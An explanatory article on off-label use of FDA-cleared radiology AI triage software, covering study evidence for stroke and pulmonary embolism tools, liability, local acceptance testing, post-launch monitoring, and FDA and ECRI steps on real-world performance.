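A high percentage can easily mislead, as a study of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, shows. Researchers at Northwell Health compared Aidoc's product with radiologists' readings of 32,501 scans over 18 months. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the software and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans overall, 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones. Iversen adds that the software may be particularly useful for helping rule out a clot.

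Yet the software missed 15% of the confirmed cases, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. The agreement figures fit that miss rate only if "negative" and "positive" refer to the software's result. In that case, about 18 of every 1,000 scans the software marked negative showed a clot. That rate is too high to rule out a clot using the software alone, though a negative result may reassure a radiologist who will read the scan anyway.

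None of these studies counted how often staff skip or skim an unflagged scan. A hospital could estimate this by comparing how long its radiologists spend on flagged and unflagged scans.

### Patients, scanners and users outside the label

There is even less evidence about other departures from the label, such as running adult-only imaging software on children. Nobody appears to have published how often US hospitals do this or how many children it has harmed. Lunde found that studies of AI devices frequently excluded vulnerable populations, so the trials don't provide this evidence either. A child's brain and skull look different from an adult's, so the software could plausibly be less accurate on children, but how much less is unknown.

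A hospital can depart from the label's **scanner or protocol** requirements without anyone intending to. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025), a syllabus from four US imaging societies, warns that performance can drop suddenly when a hospital's patients, scanners or imaging protocols change. For example, a technologist who switches to thicker slices may not know that BleedFlag's manual specifies thin ones.

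Turning on AI reconstruction is another such change, because it alters the images that other software then analyzes. Delfino and colleagues cite a case in which a neural network reconstructed a 30-year-old man's hip scan, and the images misled human readers into seeing cartilage damage that wasn't there. Detection software could make the same mistake, although the case doesn't show how often that happens.

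The **wrong user** is hardest to identify in stroke care, where several kinds of doctor may receive the alert on a phone. Brainomix's statement allows "trained clinicians", so a neurologist who opens an alert may be within the label. But a neurologist who cancels a transfer because no alert arrived goes beyond the label. Experiments suggest that clinicians who are not radiologists often follow wrong AI advice, but no study seems to have measured how often this harms stroke patients.

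The lack of reported harm proves little, partly because the reporting rules leave gaps. Hospitals must report to both FDA and the maker any death that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must report serious injuries to the maker. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) opened its problem reporting network to AI errors and called for more data on them.

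### Who may depart from the label

Clinicians may use a cleared device off-label because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit their authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. BioWorld made the same point when it reported on FDA's stroke letter, which contains recommendations to clinicians but no prohibitions.

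The maker has much less freedom than the hospital. If BleedFlag's maker promotes the software for use in children without the necessary clearance, it risks breaking the law, even if every hospital that buys the software could lawfully use it that way.

Off-label use can also shift liability. Malpractice cases generally turn on whether the clinician took reasonable care, though the details vary by state. Using a device off-label isn't negligent in itself, but a radiologist who relied on BleedFlag to rule out a bleed would have to explain why they ignored a printed warning against doing so. The maker could argue that its directions were clear, though that argument would be much weaker if its salesperson had suggested the practice. A hospital that sets an off-label rule for all its staff may also take on some of the responsibility.

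There are good arguments for allowing such use:

- Labels lag behind evidence. A maker may never file for a small group, such as children with a rare condition, because the sales wouldn't cover the cost of the study.
- FDA can't review every reasonable use in advance, as Delfino and colleagues acknowledge for imaging devices.
- Some unlabelled uses might help patients. A triage product could, for example, serve as a second check on a radiologist's reading.

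The three-centre study *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* gives some support to the idea of a second check. The software alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made 7. The paper reports a 75.9% reduction from both starting points, but the fall from 43 to 7 is 84%. Missed clots fell from 17 with radiologists alone to 2 with both. However, a product that FDA cleared only for triage has no reviewed evidence for this use, and the software's 36 false positives would take time to dismiss in a busy department.

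The main argument against off-label use is that the software's performance in that use may be unknown. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can often watch the patient's response and stop the drug, but a radiologist who treats an unflagged scan as normal may never learn of a missed bleed, because the patient may turn up at another hospital. Kitamura and colleagues warn that using AI tools beyond their approved scope may lead to inaccurate outcomes.

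This problem is worse at scale because the law protects a practitioner's judgement about a patient, but a hospital usually configures imaging software once for everyone. If BleedFlag's filter includes children, every child's head CT involves off-label use, and the radiologist on duty may not know. Widespread off-label use also gives the maker less reason to pay for a proper study, since it already has the sales.

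It makes sense to treat uses that add a check differently from uses that remove one. If a radiologist reads a child's scan in full and then looks at BleedFlag's result, the main risks are distraction and false reassurance, and the hospital should want local test results before allowing this. If the hospital uses BleedFlag's results to decide which children's scans can wait until morning, an error directly delays care, and the hospital should want something close to a clinical trial first.

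### What happens when hospitals use triage software as labelled

The best evidence comes from stroke care. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial at four Houston hospitals in 2021 and early 2022. All four started without the software's alerts, then switched them on one hospital at a time. The order was random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare. This design helps separate the software's effect from other improvements hospitals make over time.

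The trial covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot through a blood vessel. With the software on, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 11.2 minutes shorter (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). When the researchers also adjusted for the month of the trial, the estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to 0.5 to 22 minutes.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the software on were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated before it was turned on. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 (confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0), so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm.

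The death rate fell from 31% to 13%. The researchers could not clearly explain the drop, and an 11-minute gain seems unlikely to more than halve deaths. They noted that fewer patients in the later group had a blocked internal carotid artery, which is linked to a higher risk of death, although the difference in blockages between the groups could be due to chance.

The hospitals in the trial switched on the alerts together with a phone app that had group messaging and an image viewer, so the gain may have come partly from better communication. The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show whether the software caused a team to overlook anyone who needed one.

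Other stroke studies mostly compare a hospital before and after it installed the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, describes one such study of 262 patients, in which treatment began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, in 222 patients. One co-author works for the software's maker, Viz.ai. Stroke centres are constantly trying to treat patients faster, so some gains in before-and-after studies may have happened without the software.

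The results for lung clots are mixed. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) summarizes two earlier studies of how quickly radiologists reported scans that showed a clot. One found a significant reduction of 12 minutes, while the other found a reduction of 7 minutes that could easily have been due to chance.

In *Prospective Clinical Evaluation of the Miss Rate of Unassisted and AI-Assisted Radiologists* (2023), Rothenberg, Abozeed and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham expected radiologists to miss fewer clots with the software. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, patients waited less, but radiologists were no more accurate, missed no fewer clots and finished their reports no sooner. The team called for larger samples to assess the miss rate. Triage software isn't labelled as improving accuracy,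 so the shorter wait is the result relevant to the labelled claim.

The size of the benefit probably depends on how long scans waited before the software was deployed. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. A wait of more than eight hours suggests that many of those scans were not marked urgent. In Houston, stroke teams were already working quickly, so there was much less time to save.

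BleedFlag could save the most time in outpatient clinics, where scans wait longest, but only about 15% of its alerts there would be right. Using it there may still be worthwhile if an alert only changes the reading order, since a false one wastes a few minutes. It wouldn't be worthwhile if each alert woke a stroke team.

### Testing the product before switching it on

FDA regulates device makers and generally leaves hospitals to decide how to introduce a cleared product. A sensible local procedure begins with an **acceptance test**, which checks whether the software works with the hospital's own scanners and patients.

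The Houston hospitals sent scans to the software from the start of the trial but kept the alerts off until each hospital's activation date. This let them fix transfer problems without affecting care. BleedFlag's buyer could also send scans with the alerts off for two months, and check whether every eligible scan arrives, whether the software analyses it, and whether the result matches the radiologist's final report.

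Such a test is good at finding gross failures, like a scanner whose images never reach the software, but much worse at measuring accuracy. Suppose the hospital runs 500 scans, 50 of which show a bleed, and BleedFlag catches 42. The software's local sensitivity is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 92%. The hospital can't tell whether the true sensitivity matches the advertised 89% or is much lower. It could add older scans with confirmed bleeds, especially small ones, or pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

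The radiologist's report can also be wrong. If the radiologist and BleedFlag both miss a bleed, the test counts that scan as correctly unflagged. A second radiologist should read a random sample of the scans in which neither found a bleed.

Training should come shortly before launch. In Houston, the maker's staff visited each hospital two to three weeks before launch for two days of teaching, during which staff also installed the app and sent test images. Stroke coordinators and lead staff from several departments met the maker weekly. The most important lesson is what to do when there is no alert. A hospital might prefer its own staff to teach the product's limits, since the maker has an interest in people using it enthusiastically.

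The hospital should also write down its **permitted uses**. A single page is easier to follow than the manual, and for BleedFlag it might read:

| Question | Rule at this hospital |
|---|---|
| Which scans? | Head CT without contrast dye, from the three emergency scanners we tested |
| Which patients? | Adults with suspected bleeding; the system blocks anyone under 18 |
| Who receives alerts? | The radiologist on duty |
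| What does an alert change? | The order of reading, and nothing else |
| What if there is no alert? | Read the scan as usual, and never call it clear because of BleedFlag |
| What if the scan is "not analysed"? | Read it as usual and tell IT |
| Who can switch BleedFlag off? | The radiologist on duty, who then calls the head of radiology |
| Who can switch it back on? | The head of radiology, after a test on stored scans |

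The last two rows follow advice from Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has authority to intervene. He also questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives, since a clinician may only glance at an X-ray that the software has already interpreted. The hospital needs to define what the reviewer should check and audit whether the check works.

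### Monitoring after launch

Accuracy can change after launch, so the hospital has to keep measuring it. The share of scans that BleedFlag flags is the easiest number to track, but it can look normal even when there is a serious problem.

Suppose the emergency department does 250 head CTs a week and 25 show a bleed. BleedFlag should flag about 45 scans, though the total will usually vary between 33 and 57 by chance. If a faulty filter starts sending it scans with contrast dye, the total might jump to 80, and anyone tracking it would notice. But if sensitivity fell from 89% to 60%, the expected total would drop only to about 38, which is still within the usual range.

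Comparing the alerts with radiologists' final reports works much better. If BleedFlag's sensitivity fell from 89% to 60%, it would miss 10 of the week's 25 bleeds instead of about 3. A hospital could investigate whenever there are six or more misses in a week, and count small bleeds separately because the software detected them poorly from the start. The comparison only works if radiologists still read the unflagged scans carefully, since otherwise nobody would find the misses.

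The hospital should repeat a short version of the acceptance test whenever it changes a scanner or protocol, or the maker updates the software. Kitamura and colleagues also recommend giving users a contact for reporting sudden changes and including the cost of monitoring in the purchase budget. A small hospital that sees two bleeds a month on head CT can't quickly detect a change in sensitivity on its own, so hospitals have good reason to share results.

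In December 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use imaging AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will cover local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, among other things, and will require facilities to keep an inventory of their AI products. It starts in early 2027 with only 10 pilot sites, so there are no results yet.

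### FDA's request for comment on real-world performance

FDA acknowledged in the stroke letter that a device's performance in practice may not match the data its maker submits before sale. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the difference. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) describes how changes in patients, clinical practice or input data can make a model less reliable, a problem known as drift. According to the request, many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

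In a request for public comment, FDA asked what hospitals and manufacturers measure, where their data come from, what prompts them to investigate further, and how clinicians' habits affect device performance over time. It particularly wanted to hear about methods already in wide clinical use. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and that it proposed no policy change.

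A year later, the request had led to more consultation and some practical work, but apparently no new duty to monitor. FDA asked about monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. It still hasn't finalized its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which also covers their management after sale.

The most concrete step is a contract for ECRI to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real-world use. Schabacker described the contract in November 2026, and ECRI formally announced it on 3 December. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker did not give a timetable or name any participating hospitals.

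Delfino and colleagues note that FDA can already order surveillance after sale for a moderate- or high-risk device if, among other grounds, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Stroke and brain-bleed triage products seem like reasonable candidates, because a missed case can cause death or lasting disability. Such an order would bind the maker, but the maker would still need hospitals to supply the radiologists' final readings.
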